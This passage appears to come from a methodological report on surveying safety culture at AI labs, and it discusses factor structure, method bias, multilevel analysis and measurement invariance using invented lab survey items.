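A single score is easy to explain and to track from year to year, and it gives managers less opportunity to pick out whichever dimension looks best. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Safety First*, surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm with 11 psychological safety items covering personal comfort with taking risks, respect within the team and learning from mistakes. They averaged all 11 without reporting a factor analysis, and found that each extra point on that average went with about 30 percent higher odds of using AI tools at work.

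The finding is clear, but managers would struggle to act on it. Reich and colleagues did not report the result for each group of items, so managers can't tell whether the people who avoided AI tools feared criticism for mistakes or felt that their teammates did not value them. A single score is most useful for noticing that something has changed.

The total is also more reliable. In the worked example, the factors account for 94 percent of its variance, compared with 84 percent for a subscale, and the rest is noise. Fewer scores also mean fewer false alarms. A lab that reports four scores for each of 20 divisions has 80 scores, and about four would look unusual at the 5 percent level even if all the divisions were the same.

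This is a good reason not to give small teams a four-part profile. It matters much less for a whole lab, because averaging over people reduces noise just as averaging over items does. If individual scores have a standard deviation of .8 points, the average of 200 independent answers has a standard error of about .06. Chance therefore doesn't explain the difference when a lab scores 4 on three dimensions and 2 on the fourth.

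Answers in the American reactor survey were closely related, which gives a lab some reason to expect a strong general factor in its own survey, though that factor may not be safety culture. Such results justify checking whether a total score is appropriate, but they do not show that the lab's own staff answer in the same way.

### The case for several

If staff fear speaking up, a lab might train or replace some team leads. If they expect launches to go ahead despite safety concerns, it could give a safety team the power to stop a launch. A half-point drop in the total score would not show which of these remedies the lab needs.

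However, the profile helps only if a remedy for one dimension mostly changes that dimension. As Steijn notes, there is only thin evidence that interventions change even overall safety climate. If the dimensions correlate above .9, a lab might also build its whole safety programme around a small dip in one score that was mostly noise. Before acting on a low score, the lab could interview some of the people who gave low ratings about what they had in mind.

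The low subscale figures understate the case for reporting several scores, because readers of a profile look at the gaps between scores. In the worked example, the general factor affects the leadership and delay scores equally, so it cancels out of the gap between them. For a single employee, 62 percent of the variance in that gap comes from the specific factors, and the rest is noise that shrinks when the lab averages over many people.

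Separate scores also show a weak dimension that an average would hide, like the low delay score behind the 3.5 average in the earlier comparison of two labs. But gaps between dimensions depend partly on wording. Staff may find it easier to agree with "People on my team admit their mistakes openly" than with "Launch dates here move when a safety team needs more time". A delay score of 3 next to a psychological safety score of 4 might therefore be weak evidence about the lab. A fall in the delay score from 4 to 3 in one year, on the same items, would be stronger evidence.

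### When the statistics barely separate a dimension

A dimension can matter for decisions even when it correlates almost perfectly with another. Rönkkö and Cho point out that biological sex and gender identity can correlate above .99 in a population, although they are different concepts with different causes and consequences. Conversely, two thermometers that measure the same quantity correlate only about .45 if one works only above freezing and the other only below it. The size of a correlation therefore can't establish whether two concepts are the same.

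Correlations also don't reflect differences in average ratings. Suppose every employee rates willingness to delay exactly two points below leadership commitment, so a 5 for leadership goes with a 3 for delay, and a 4 with a 2. The two ratings correlate perfectly, and a factor analysis would find one factor. A board would still want to know about the gap, because it suggests that staff who rate their leaders' commitment highly doubt that the lab would delay a launch.

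A lab should not decide what to report from factor correlations alone. If the leadership and delay factors are indistinguishable, the lab can merge them in the model and stop claiming that staff see them as separate. It can still report the average of the delay items on its own line, next to last year's figure.

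## Other reasons why answers cluster

A strong general factor may have little to do with safety. Staff who like their employer or fear being identified may give every item a similar rating. Items can also correlate because they are worded alike.

### Two unrelated dimensions that correlate

Suppose employees' views of leadership commitment are completely unrelated to their views of willingness to delay. Every item loads .6 on its own factor, but also .35 on a tendency to answer favourably whatever the question. Two items on the same dimension then correlate .6 × .6 + .35 × .35, or about .48. A leadership item and a delay item share only the tendency, so they correlate .35 × .35, or about .12. An analyst who knows nothing of the tendency would estimate the factor correlation as

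.12 ÷ .48 = .25.

A model with two correlated factors would fit exactly. In a bifactor model of all 20 items, the tendency would appear as a general factor with loadings of .35, and the lab could easily name that factor "safety culture".

The same tendency inflates real correlations. If the two dimensions truly correlated .5, the analyst would estimate .63.

### Liking the company

Such a tendency can come from the halo effect, in which a general impression influences specific judgements. An engineer who admires the founders and expects her equity to make her rich may give high ratings to the lab's promotions, meetings and launch decisions, including those she knows little about. People also assume that certain qualities go together. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024), a review of how measurement methods distort results, cites research in which people who saw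 a leader as charismatic also rated that leader as effective, whether or not the rating was accurate.

Halo is hard to separate from culture, as a Japanese hospital survey shows. Hata, Nitta and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement*, analysed 1,500 employees' answers. People who reported more psychological safety gave higher ratings on all 12 dimensions of the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, and also reported more energy and dedication at work. A general good feeling would produce this pattern, since energy and dedication are not safety matters. But the standardised coefficients ranged from .29 for the reporting of events to .63 for open communication, and a halo that affected every answer equally would not explain that range.

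A lab can test for halo by adding a few marker items unrelated to safety, such as "The office equipment here is good". In the invented example, a marker item with the same .35 loading on the tendency would correlate .12 with every safety item, as much as leadership items correlate with delay items. The lab would then have no evidence that the two dimensions are related. If the marker correlated only .02 with the safety items, the tendency would explain little of the correlation between leadership and delay items.

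This test has two weaknesses. First, Spector, Rosen and colleagues (2019), in *A New Perspective on Method Variance*, argue that several sources of distortion affect each measure differently, so a question about equipment may pick up less halo than one about leaders. Using several different markers would be safer than using one. Second, liking can be an effect of safety culture. An employee may admire her lab for postponing a profitable release, and subtracting that admiration would remove part of what the survey should measure.

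### One questionnaire, one sitting

Halo is one of many sources of common method variance, which is variation that comes from how researchers measure something rather than from the thing itself. Others include a respondent's passing mood, habit of agreeing and wish to seem consistent. Podsakoff and colleagues averaged the results of seven reviews that had used factor analysis to divide variance into trait, method and random error. The intended trait explained 41 percent of the variance, the method 24 percent, and random error about a third. If the method's whole share came from one tendency common to every item, two unrelated dimensions would appear to correlate at about .37 (.24 ÷ (.41 + .24)). This is a worst case, because method effects usually differ between items.

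In data from 59 meta-analyses, correlations between two favourable variables, such as good leadership and job satisfaction, were on average 1.65 times as large when one person rated both variables as when different people rated them. Other combinations of variables gave ratios from 1.61 to 2.51.

Researchers still disagree about how much of this gap is bias. Podsakoff and colleagues cite Spector's suggestion that the problem may be an urban legend, and list Bozionelos and Simmering, who wrote *Methodological Threat or Myth*, among those who think it exaggerated. The sceptics have a good case where surveys ask about perceptions. If one engineer rates the leaders and another rates the launch schedule, their answers may be weakly related because the two have had different experiences. One person's ratings of both could correlate more highly because they reflect the same experiences, without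 any bias.

Sceptics can also argue that random error weakens correlations and so offsets some of the inflation. This is much less reassuring in a factor analysis, which removes the random error but leaves the shared tendency. In the invented example, the average scores on five leadership items and five delay items correlate .21, and factor analysis raises the estimate to .25.

The most popular statistical check, Harman's single-factor test, is weak. Researchers usually see a problem only if the first factor or component accounts for more than half of the total variance. With four unrelated dimensions and the same loadings as before, the first component would account for only 24 percent. The lab would pass the test even though every correlation between its dimensions was spurious.

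Changing the survey design works better. Schulte and colleagues divided the members of each work unit into seven groups and asked each group about a different dimension of climate, so that no one's mood could affect answers about two dimensions. To copy this, a lab would need many teams. Suppose 400 employees work in 50 teams of eight, and half of each team rates leadership while the other half rates delay. With an ICC of .15, the average of four people's answers has a reliability of only .41. If the two dimensions truly correlated .8 across teams, the team averages would correlate about .33, and after correction for unreliability the 95 percent interval would run from about .2 to above 1.

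The lab could instead ask the questions about leadership and the questions about delay a month apart. Podsakoff and colleagues report that gaps of three weeks to a month noticeably weaken correlations, while a gap of one hour does not. But a gap may do little to reduce leniency or habits of agreeing, and the lab would again need a personal code to match each person's answers.

Weijters and colleagues found that items on the same topic correlated .62 when next to each other and .35 when at least six places apart. A lab that puts its five delay items together on one page may therefore find a delay factor partly because of the layout. Item order is easy to change, and randomising it for each respondent avoids favouring any one grouping.

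### Reversed items

Survey designers often reverse some items, so that agreement means a worse culture, to catch people who agree with everything. The analyst then recodes the answers so that a high number is always good. If respondents miss the reversal, their recoded answers are the opposite of what they meant on every reversed item. In simulations by Schmitt and Stults (1985) and Woods (2006), about 10 percent of respondents making this mistake were enough to produce a separate factor or make a correct one-factor model fit badly.

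A small share of careless respondents can make one dimension look like two. Suppose a scale measures one dimension, every item loads .7, and 10 percent of people carelessly answer the reversed items as if they were ordinary ones. After recoding, a reversed item and an ordinary one correlate .49 among careful respondents and −.49 among careless ones. If the average answer is "neutral", the overall correlation is .9 × .49 − .1 × .49, or about .39, while items worded in the same direction still correlate .49. The single dimension now looks like two factors correlating .80.

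The distortion is worse when most people answer favourably, as they often do in safety surveys. If the average rating is 4 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, careless respondents average 2 on the recoded reversed items. This pulls the reversed items closer together and lowers the apparent correlation between the factors to about .61. A lab could mistake the two factors for real dimensions, particularly if most of the reversed items concerned one topic.

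Hata and colleagues dropped the reversed item in Edmondson's scale about the team holding mistakes against people because it loaded negatively even after recoding. The other six items loaded between .60 and .84. A translation problem, a coding error or a different understanding of blame in that hospital seems more likely than careless reading. In the example above, more than half of the respondents would have to miss the reversal before the loading turned negative, and the researchers had already excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The scale's two other reversed items also loaded normally. Hata and colleagues suggest that the item may behave differently in hierarchical health care settings.

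The twelve illustrative lab items include no reverse-worded items, which avoids a spurious factor but makes it harder to spot people who agree with everything. A lab that wants reverse-worded items should put the same number in each dimension, so that the direction of wording cannot be mistaken for a dimension and the analyst can add a separate factor for those items. Podsakoff and colleagues cite a study in which warning respondents about negatively worded items reduced careless answers but did not eliminate the problem.

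### Items that mean nearly the same thing

Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) argue in *Predicting Survey Responses* that the meaning of the items determines many of the correlations in surveys. Their example is that someone who agrees that today is Monday will agree that tomorrow is Tuesday. They used two language-processing programs to measure how similar in meaning each pair of items was, without using any answers, and then checked how well those similarities accounted for the correlations in real surveys.

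Similarity in meaning between items explained 79 percent of the variation in their correlations in a leadership survey of 1,649 people at a financial company. It explained 53 percent among 255 employees of a research agency, mostly scientists and engineers, and 47 percent among 981 members of Norway's armed forces. But it explained only 0.4 percent in a personality test.

The 79 percent figure probably overstates the programs' performance, because they could not distinguish "It is raining" from "It is not raining", and the researchers used leadership theory to decide which item pairs should correlate negatively. The main finding is still a serious warning for factor analysis. The leadership survey had a CFI of .93 and an RMSEA of .05, and Arnulf and colleagues conclude that writing items with related meanings is an easy way to get good fit.

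In the illustrative lab items, all three leadership items begin with "Senior leaders", and two of the three delay items begin with "This lab". Staff might answer the items in each set consistently partly because of these shared openings. A lab should vary the openings and describe different situations within each dimension. Some overlap in meaning will remain, because items on one dimension have to be about the same thing.

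The scores can still be useful even if answers cluster because the items have similar meanings. According to *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, which develops the same theory, the meaning of items predicts how they relate to one another, but not how highly people rate them.

### Predicting the structure with language models

Newer programs turn a whole sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Researchers can run a factor analysis on the similarities between survey items before anyone answers the survey. Yanitski and Westbury (2026) review the results so far in *semanticfa*. Hommel and Arslan (2025) trained a model to predict correlations and tested it on new items. After an adjustment for sampling error, its predictions correlated .59 with the real correlations between items, which leaves about 65 percent of the variation unexplained,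 and .84 with those between whole scales.

Yanitski and Westbury tested their own software on a 50-item personality questionnaire that 874,434 people had answered. The software's measure of how similar two items were in meaning correlated .46 with the correlation between people's answers to them. Of the five factors they extracted from the wording, three each corresponded mainly to a single trait, but the other two mixed extraversion items with agreeableness items. The method also handled reversed items badly: it scored opposite statements about the same trait roughly as similar as statements about different traits.

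A general factor can appear in the wording of survey items alone. Kojima and colleagues (2026) found one in the embeddings of 145 psychiatric symptom items. Its loadings almost matched those of the general factor in people's answers, scoring .97 on the usual measure of agreement, where 1 means identical patterns. That score is weaker evidence than it seems, because embeddings make even unrelated sentences look somewhat similar, and two sets of loadings that are all positive and of similar size will nearly always score close to 1. The narrower factors differed more. Insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in the answers but not in the wording, perhaps because they occur together in people.

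For a lab with few respondents, these tools seem most useful for checking draft surveys. They could flag two delay items that are near duplicates, or a leadership item whose meaning is closer to the delay items. The item about asking one's team to postpone a launch is probably worth checking. According to *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025), the model that Wulff and Mata trained on 200,000 item pairs is public, so the lab could use it. Hommel and Arslan's model is not public.

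Tools that analyse a questionnaire's wording are a poor basis for deciding how many factors it has. Feraco and Toffalini (2025) tested factor models on the wording of a questionnaire about character strengths and on 31,697 people's answers. Every model that fitted the wording also fitted the answers, but so did about half of the models they had rejected based on the wording. A draft questionnaire that fails such a test may therefore still be good. *When Can Text Embeddings Replace Item Calibration*, a 2026 study of adaptive testing, found that embeddings recovered people's trait profiles almost as accurately as item parameters estimated from real answers, but cautioned that embeddings may not be precise enough for reliable standard errors.

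Results from Feng and colleagues also suggest that using item wording to supplement small samples helps only modestly. With 250 respondents, their method reduced the sample needed by only 4 to 9 percent. With 50 respondents, it was not clearly more accurate than a simpler method that ignored wording and expected the same typical loading for every item in two of their three surveys, including one of US federal employees. Most of the benefit came from assuming that loadings are usually moderate, which a lab could do without a language model.

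### Staff who do not trust the survey

An employee who doubts that a survey is anonymous may give only safe answers. Unlike an employee who doesn't respond, she adds answers to the analysis that look like those of a contented colleague. If she fears retaliation, that fear may even lead her to give psychological safety a high score.

Suppose 20 percent of staff tick "agree" for every favourable item out of fear, and the rest answer candidly. Among the candid staff, items load .7 on their factors, factors correlate .50 and ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The effect of the fearful answers on the results depends on what the candid staff think.

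| Average rating by candid staff | Average for all respondents | Apparent factor correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | .50 |
| 3 | 3.2 | .64 |
| 2 | 2.4 | .81 |

Safe answers of "agree" do not affect the correlation between factors when candid staff also average "agree". They raise it more as candid ratings fall, because the two groups then differ on every item at once. The false general factor is therefore strongest at the labs with the worst safety climate, where a board most needs to see which dimension is weak.

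Attention checks and reversed items would not catch frightened employees, because they would read the questions carefully and answer reversed items in the expected direction. Anonymity could help, but Podsakoff and colleagues cite evidence that complete anonymity can make people less accurate and less careful, as well as more willing to admit to undesirable behaviour. A contradictory promise of anonymity, like AIWI's on metadata, could make matters worse.

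A lab could measure the effect of fear by randomly assigning half of its staff to the usual internal survey and half to a version that an outside body runs without asking about teams. If 200 people answered each version and the outside one removed all the fear, the average in the middle row would fall from 3.2 to 3.0. If individual scores have a standard deviation of .8, that drop is 2.5 standard errors, so the lab would probably detect it. The change in the factor correlation, from .64 to .50, would be harder to detect with so few people. The lab should therefore look at the averages first, even if it is mainly interested in the factor structure.

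### What the answers can rule out

The pattern of correlations between items can rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that one general feeling produces all the answers. If items consistently correlate more within dimensions than across them, and the lab has mixed their order and balanced their wording, respondents are probably distinguishing something about the content.

A lab cannot tell from the survey answers alone why the dimensions correlate. Real safety culture, affection for the company, a good mood and fear would all produce positive correlations between answers about leadership and answers about delay. To tell these causes apart, the lab needs other evidence, such as ratings from different people, an experiment or records of what the company did.

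Some records, like the survey, depend on how candid staff are. Hata and colleagues compared hospital departments' scores with the number of incidents that staff reported per person. Departments with more psychological safety reported fewer incidents (standardised coefficient −.67, with the other dimensions held equal), but departments with better ratings for supervisors' support of safety reported more (.59). The researchers suspect that the latter departments report a larger share of their incidents rather than having more. The coefficients may also be unstable, because there were 14 overlapping predictors and 98 departments.

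A release calendar depends much less than a survey does on what staff are willing to report. A lab could list every launch for which safety tests were running late and note whether the date moved. If staff rated the lab highly on willingness to delay but the dates had almost never moved, the lab would have good reason to suspect halo or fear, even if its factor model fitted well.

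## Comparing teams and labs

A board will probably ask how its lab's scores compare with other labs', and managers will ask about their own teams. Both questions are about group averages, but a factor structure found among individuals may not hold for the teams or labs they belong to.

### Differences between people and differences between labs

When employees of one lab respond to the statement "This lab postpones a release when planned safety tests are unfinished", they are all rating the same lab. If two of them disagree, the cause must be what each has seen, whom each works for, or how each tends to answer. When the averages of two labs differ, the cause may be the labs' conduct. Correlations among survey items can therefore have different causes and very different sizes within labs than between labs.

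The table shows two invented industries of six labs each, with the same leadership averages in both.

| Lab | Leadership commitment | Willingness to delay, industry 1 | Willingness to delay, industry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| C | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| D | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| E | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| *Correlation between lab averages* | | .99 | .03 |
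| *Factor correlation within each lab* | | .30 | .95 |

In industry 1, staff at every lab clearly distinguish leadership from delay, but the lab averages for the two rise and fall together, perhaps because commercial pressure weakens both. The same could be true of all four dimensions, which would give four factors within each lab but only one across lab averages. In industry 2, staff answer from a single overall impression of their employer, but the lab averages for leadership and delay are unrelated, perhaps because a parent company or regulator sets the release rules.

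Hospital surveys have found differences in both directions. *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture* (Sorra and Dyer, 2010) analysed answers from 50,513 staff in 2,267 units of 331 American hospitals. The survey's 12 dimensions correlated .42 on average among individuals, .50 among units and .56 among hospitals. Some of the rise probably comes from averaging, which reduces noise. Dividing .42 by the scales' average reliability of .77, to correct for noise in individual answers, gives about .55, close to the .56 for hospitals.

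Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues (2006), in *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, found the opposite pattern among 10,843 health workers in 203 clinical areas, such as intensive care units and clinics. Their six factors correlated less between clinical areas than between individuals. They add that attitudes in airlines generally vary more between fleets and departments than between companies. An average for a whole lab could therefore hide large differences inside it.

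Different factor structures for individuals and groups seem fairly common. Strauss and Preacher cite a 2016 review in which nearly a third of the published models covering both levels had different numbers of factors at each, usually fewer for groups.

### What six labs can show

AIWI's survey covers six labs, so a table of lab averages would have only six rows even if every employee answered. Once the analyst subtracts an item's mean across labs, its six values add up to zero, so any five determine the sixth. The averages of 20 items can therefore vary in at most five independent directions. Five components would account for all the variance even if the items were unrelated, each explaining 20 percent on average, and an analyst could easily mistake the largest for real factors.

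With six labs, a correlation between lab averages must exceed .81 to reach the 5 percent significance level. Among 190 correlations between unrelated items, nine or ten would exceed .81 by chance. A correlation of .85 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about .12 to .98. Six labs are too few to estimate a lab-level factor structure, and surveying more people at each lab would not help, because it would only make the six averages more precise.

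A factor model implies that something unobserved makes the dimensions move together, and would do so at a seventh lab or next year. Six labs are too few to support that inference, even if they are the whole population of interest. In that case, the .99 in industry 1 would have no sampling error, but it would only describe those six companies.

Pooling individuals across labs gives the analyst more people but no more labs. Meuleman and Billiet (2009), in *A Monte Carlo sample size study*, set out the basic relation:

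total covariance = covariance between groups + covariance within groups.

If 15 percent of the variance in each dimension lies between labs, an analysis that ignored the labs would give a factor correlation of about .40 in industry 1 (.85 × .30 + .15 × .99) and about .81 in industry 2. Both figures mostly reflect differences within labs. An analyst who pooled the labs in industry 2 would see leadership and delay as nearly one factor, and would miss that the labs' averages on the two are unrelated.

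If the analyst first subtracts each lab's average from its employees' answers, the estimates return to .30 and .95, but this also removes the differences between the labs.

### When a group average means something

An average can describe a group poorly when groups differ so little that chance decides their ranking, or when the members of a group disagree so much that no one holds the average view.

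The ICC, the share of variance that lies between groups, bears on the first problem. In Sorra and Dyer's hospitals, it averaged .10 per item for units and .05 for hospitals. Around nine-tenths of the variation was therefore between colleagues in the same unit. An average can still be reliable if enough people contribute to it:

reliability of an average = k × ICC ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC),

where k is the number of respondents in the group. The table shows how many respondents per group the formula requires.

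| ICC | For a reliability of .70 | For a reliability of .80 |
|---|---|---|
| .15 | 14 | 23 |
| .10 | 21 | 36 |
| .05 | 45 | 76 |
| .02 | 115 | 196 |

With 200 respondents per lab and an ICC of .05, lab averages would have a reliability of about .91, which is high enough to compare labs. A team of eight with an ICC of .15 reaches only .59, so ranking teams of that size would reward and punish them largely for luck. Departments of 25 would reach .82 with the same ICC of .15.

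In the American reactor survey, the reliability of site averages varied widely between dimensions. Morrow and colleagues had about 46 respondents per site and report an F statistic for each factor, which compares the variance between sites with the variance within them. The reliability of a site's average is 1 − 1/F, which gives .80 for management commitment, .51 for willingness to raise concerns and .30 for personal responsibility. Morrow and colleagues report that four factors exceeded .70, but fewer do under this formula, so they may have calculated reliability differently. A reliability of .51 shrinks a correlation with plant performance to about 71 percent of its true size, so willingness to raise concerns could look less important than management commitment only because its site averages were less reliable.

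The usual measure of agreement within a group, r<sub>wg</sub>, compares the spread of answers with the spread that random ticking would produce:

r<sub>wg</sub> = 1 − variance of the group's answers ÷ variance of random answers.

On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2. Suppose one team of five answers 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3, and another answers 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1. Both average 4. The first team's variance is .5, so its r<sub>wg</sub> is .75, above the common threshold of .70. The second team's variance is 3, so its r<sub>wg</sub> is negative, which analysts treat as zero. An average of 4 describes the first team well but hides one person's strong disagreement in the second.

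The threshold is easy to pass when most people answer favourably. If each person chose between "agree" and "strongly agree" by tossing a coin, the variance would be .25 and r<sub>wg</sub> would be .88, even though the answers were random. High agreement within groups also doesn't mean that the groups differ. Most of the reactor staff strongly agreed with the items on personal responsibility for safety, so agreement within sites must have been high, but the sites were too similar to rank reliably by their averages.

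How much agreement a lab needs depends on the claim it wants to make. Chan (1998) distinguishes five ways in which individual answers can form a group-level measure. In the simplest, the average summarises individuals' answers, whether or not they agree. The average of "On my team, I can say that a result worries me without it counting against me" could summarise how safe members feel in this way. But Edmondson defines psychological safety as a shared belief, and a team average can represent a shared belief only if the members agree. Items such as "People on my team admit their mistakes openly" are better for that purpose because they ask each person about the team.

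Another of Chan's forms uses disagreement itself as the measure. *Dispersion-composition models in multilevel research* recommends this approach for capturing how much members' judgements vary, but warns of built-in constraints on using averages and variances together. For example, a team that averages 4.8 out of 5 has little room to disagree. The spread can be very informative around the middle of the scale. If a lab averages 3 on willingness to delay because everyone ticked "neutral", its staff may not know how willing it is. If half ticked 1 and half ticked 5, two parts of the company have probably seen different conduct, and the lab should report them separately.

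### A factor model at each level

*Applying multilevel confirmatory factor analysis techniques to the study of leadership* (Dyer, Hanges and Hall, 2005) describes a procedure for testing the factor structure of a group-level construct. Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis splits every answer into the group's average and the person's deviation from it, then fits a factor model to each part. The two models can differ in their loadings and number of factors.

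An ordinary factor analysis of the team averages would produce factors that blend differences between teams with differences between individuals. With teams of eight and an ICC of .10, real team differences contribute .10 to the variance of the averages, and individual differences contribute .90 ÷ 8, or about .11. More than half of the variance would therefore come from individuals. The multilevel model estimates the individual part and removes it.

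The method needs many groups. Meuleman and Billiet simulated surveys with one factor, four items and an ICC of .08. With 20 groups, the group-level estimates were badly biased. Forty groups could be enough to study a simple group-level factor structure. Detecting how a characteristic of the groups affects the factor took at least 60 groups for large effects and more than 100 for smaller ones. They also cite Hox and Maas, who had warned against using the method with fewer than 100 groups. A survey with four factors and 20 items would need more groups than the simulated surveys did.

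Six labs are far too few, but one large lab might have enough teams. Four hundred respondents in 50 teams of eight would just exceed the lowest of these figures, and 1,000 respondents in 125 teams would exceed all of them. The results would describe differences between teams, which suits items about the team, such as those on psychological safety and deference to expertise. This is less suitable for items about the whole lab, because when two teams rate the lab's willingness to delay differently, the gap reflects what each team sees of the same company.

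A model can fit well overall but describe groups poorly. Sexton and colleagues' final six-factor model, which kept 30 of the original 40 items, had a CFI of .90 and an RMSEA of .03. But when they calculated the SRMR separately for each level, it was .04 within clinical areas and .17 between them, which means the model described individuals well but clinical areas poorly.

Sorra and Dyer fitted each of their 12 dimensions separately, so their results support grouping the items within a dimension but don't show that hospitals differ in 12 distinct ways. Teamwork across units and handoffs between units correlated .64 among individuals and .81 among hospitals, just above the .80 limit they suggest for distinct dimensions.

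In simulations with items that had two answer options, Lin and Hsu (2022) found that the performance of separate fit indices for groups depended mainly on the ICC and the loadings. If a lab's teams barely differ, these indices may be a poor guide to whether the team-level model is right. Geldhof, Preacher and Zyphur (2014) show how to estimate a scale's reliability separately within and between groups, which a lab should do before it interprets either model.

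### Whether the items work the same way at every lab

Comparing labs also requires measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the factor in the same way in every group. For this purpose, the factor model needs an intercept:

answer = intercept + loading × factor + unique part.

The intercept is the answer expected from someone who scores zero on the factor. Analysts leave the answers unstandardised because standardising them within each lab would erase the differences between the labs' averages. They then test three increasingly strict models.

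| Step | What must be the same at every lab | What the analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factors | Whether the same dimensions appear |
| Metric | The loadings | Correlations between factors |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average scores |

If the delay scale includes the item "This lab would move a launch if the safety team asked", different release practices could make that item fail at each step.

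- At a lab where a few executives decide on launches in private, most staff never learn what the safety team asked for. They may answer from their general opinion of the leaders, so the item loads on leadership commitment.
- At a lab whose safety team has a formal veto, nearly everyone may agree with the item, whatever they think of the lab's willingness to wait in other situations. The item then has a small loading.
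- At a lab that releases each model gradually, to a few testers and then to more users, there may be no single launch to move. Staff who think the lab is very willing to wait might still tick "neutral". The loading could be the same as elsewhere, but the intercept would be lower.

The third case can bias a comparison without any obvious sign. Suppose two labs with 200 respondents each are equally willing to delay, but the item's intercept is .4 points lower at the lab with gradual releases. On a five-item scale, that lab's average score would be .08 lower, which equals the standard error of the difference between the labs if individual scores have a standard deviation of .8. A bias of this size could make a real gap look much larger or hide it.

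### The usual rule and small groups

The usual rule, from a 2002 simulation study by Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold, accepts each stricter model if the CFI falls by no more than .01. It follows from the formula for the CFI that

fall in CFI = (rise in χ² − added degrees of freedom) ÷ (χ²₀ − df₀),

where the subscript 0 again marks the independence model. With 20 items and four factors, the scalar step adds 16 degrees of freedom for two labs, because it makes 20 intercepts equal but lets four factor averages differ. For 400 people with the correlations of the earlier invented comparison, χ²₀ − df₀ is about 3,160.

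If the items load .7 and have a standard deviation of 1, the shifted launch item would raise χ² by about 41 on average, or 25 more than the 16 expected by chance. A χ² difference test would usually detect this, because its 5 percent limit is 26.3. But the CFI covers all 20 items, so one shifted item would lower it by only 25 ÷ 3,160, or .008, and would usually pass the rule.

With 50 respondents per lab, the same item would raise χ² by only about 22, so the χ² test would usually miss it as well, and a small lab could accept a flawed survey. A small lab could also reject a sound survey, because even if every item worked identically at both labs, chance alone would lower the CFI by more than .01 in about 9 percent of comparisons. With 200 respondents per lab, this would almost never happen.

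It is more informative to look at particular items. The analyst can let the launch item have its own intercept at each lab and see how much the gap in delay scores changes. Meuleman and Billiet did something similar with four questions on immigration in 21 European countries. They let the first question have its own loading in Hungary and its own intercept in Hungary and Denmark, and kept all other loadings and intercepts equal across countries. This is called partial invariance, and they considered the three remaining questions enough for meaningful comparisons.

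Cole, Bedeian and Feild gave 20 leadership items to 4,909 employees of one multinational company, some online and some on paper (*The Measurement Equivalence of Web-Based and Paper-and-Pencil Measures of Transformational Leadership*). The two versions passed all three steps, so invariance is achievable. This was an easier test than a comparison of labs, because the groups had the same employer and differed mainly in survey format.

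Safety culture researchers have often compared groups without reporting a test of whether the survey measures the same factors in each group. Siegl and colleagues compare scores across 15 organisations in their report on the British nuclear inventory, but they describe no such test in the main text. Sexton and colleagues say they could not check whether their factors held across countries or job categories.

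### Alignment as a fallback

If several items fail the scalar step, the analyst can try the alignment method, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén proposed in 2014. It starts from the configural model, in which each lab has its own loadings and intercepts. That model cannot determine the labs' factor averages, because a lab's lower answers could come from either a lower average or lower intercepts. Alignment chooses the factor averages and variances that make most loadings and intercepts nearly equal across labs and let a few differ a lot, much as factor rotation favors many small loadings and a few large ones.

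Suppose five items on willingness to delay all have a loading of 1. At lab A, all five intercepts are 3.5. At lab B, four are 3.3 and the launch item's is 2.5. Based on simple averages, lab B is .36 points less willing to delay. The alignment method would instead put lab B about .2 lower, which fits four items exactly and treats the launch item as an exception.

The alignment method assumes that most items are comparable, and analysts often trust it only if no more than about a quarter of the loadings and intercepts differ across groups. The delay scale could easily violate this assumption, since most of its items may be about releases. If gradual releases lowered the answers to four of the five items by the same amount, the results would wrongly show less willingness to delay, and the one comparable item would look like the exception. A lab could reduce this risk by including delay items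 that do not depend on how it releases models, such as the one about holding back a training run.

### Safety researchers and product staff

Comparisons inside a lab can have the same problems. Safety researchers may know which requests for more time the lab granted, while product staff may see only that a date moved. Safety researchers might then judge leaders mainly by whether they wait, so that leadership and delay correlate .9 among them but .3 among product staff. If safety researchers were 20 percent of the respondents and the groups had the same averages, the correlation in the whole sample would be .2 × .9 + .8 × .3 = .42, which describes neither group.

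No published data show whether AI lab staff differ in this way. Hospital professions do differ in their average ratings, which ranged from 2.80 to 3.55 across five professional groups in the Norwegian study *Patient safety in surgical environments*. These differences don't show whether factor structure varies between professions, but they can create a factor when an analyst pools the groups' answers.

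Suppose three survey items mention safety teams: the leadership item on computing power and two delay items, one on launch dates moving and one on moving a launch if the safety team asks. Suppose also that safety researchers are 30 percent of the respondents and rate these three items 1.5 standard deviations lower than product staff do, but that the two groups rate the other items the same. Within each group, items correlate .49 if they share a dimension and .245 if they don't.

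The difference between the groups adds .3 × .7 × 1.5², or about .47, to the covariance of any two of the three items and to the variance of each. In the mixed sample, the computing power item correlates (.245 + .47) ÷ 1.47, or about .49, with the two delay items, but only .40 with the other leadership items. The two delay items correlate .65 with each other. An exploratory analysis could easily produce a factor from the three items, which the analyst might name "respect for the safety team", although neither group's answers contain such a factor. If the groups differed by one standard deviation instead of 1.5, the computing power item would correlate .38 with the delay items and .45 with the other leadership items, so the analysis would be less likely to produce the false factor.

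Subtracting each group's average from its members' answers removes the effect, and the lab can then report the gap between safety researchers and product staff separately. The lab only needs to ask whether each respondent does mainly safety work or mainly other work, which reveals less about them than a job title would.

Few labs are likely to have enough safety staff for a separate factor analysis, but an outside survey could pool staff from several labs. Glass.ai identified 373 people at four labs. If 48 percent of them answered, there would be about 180 responses, enough for a rough test of whether safety staff distinguish leadership from delay. The analyst would have to subtract each lab's average and assume that safety researchers at all four labs understand the items in the same way.
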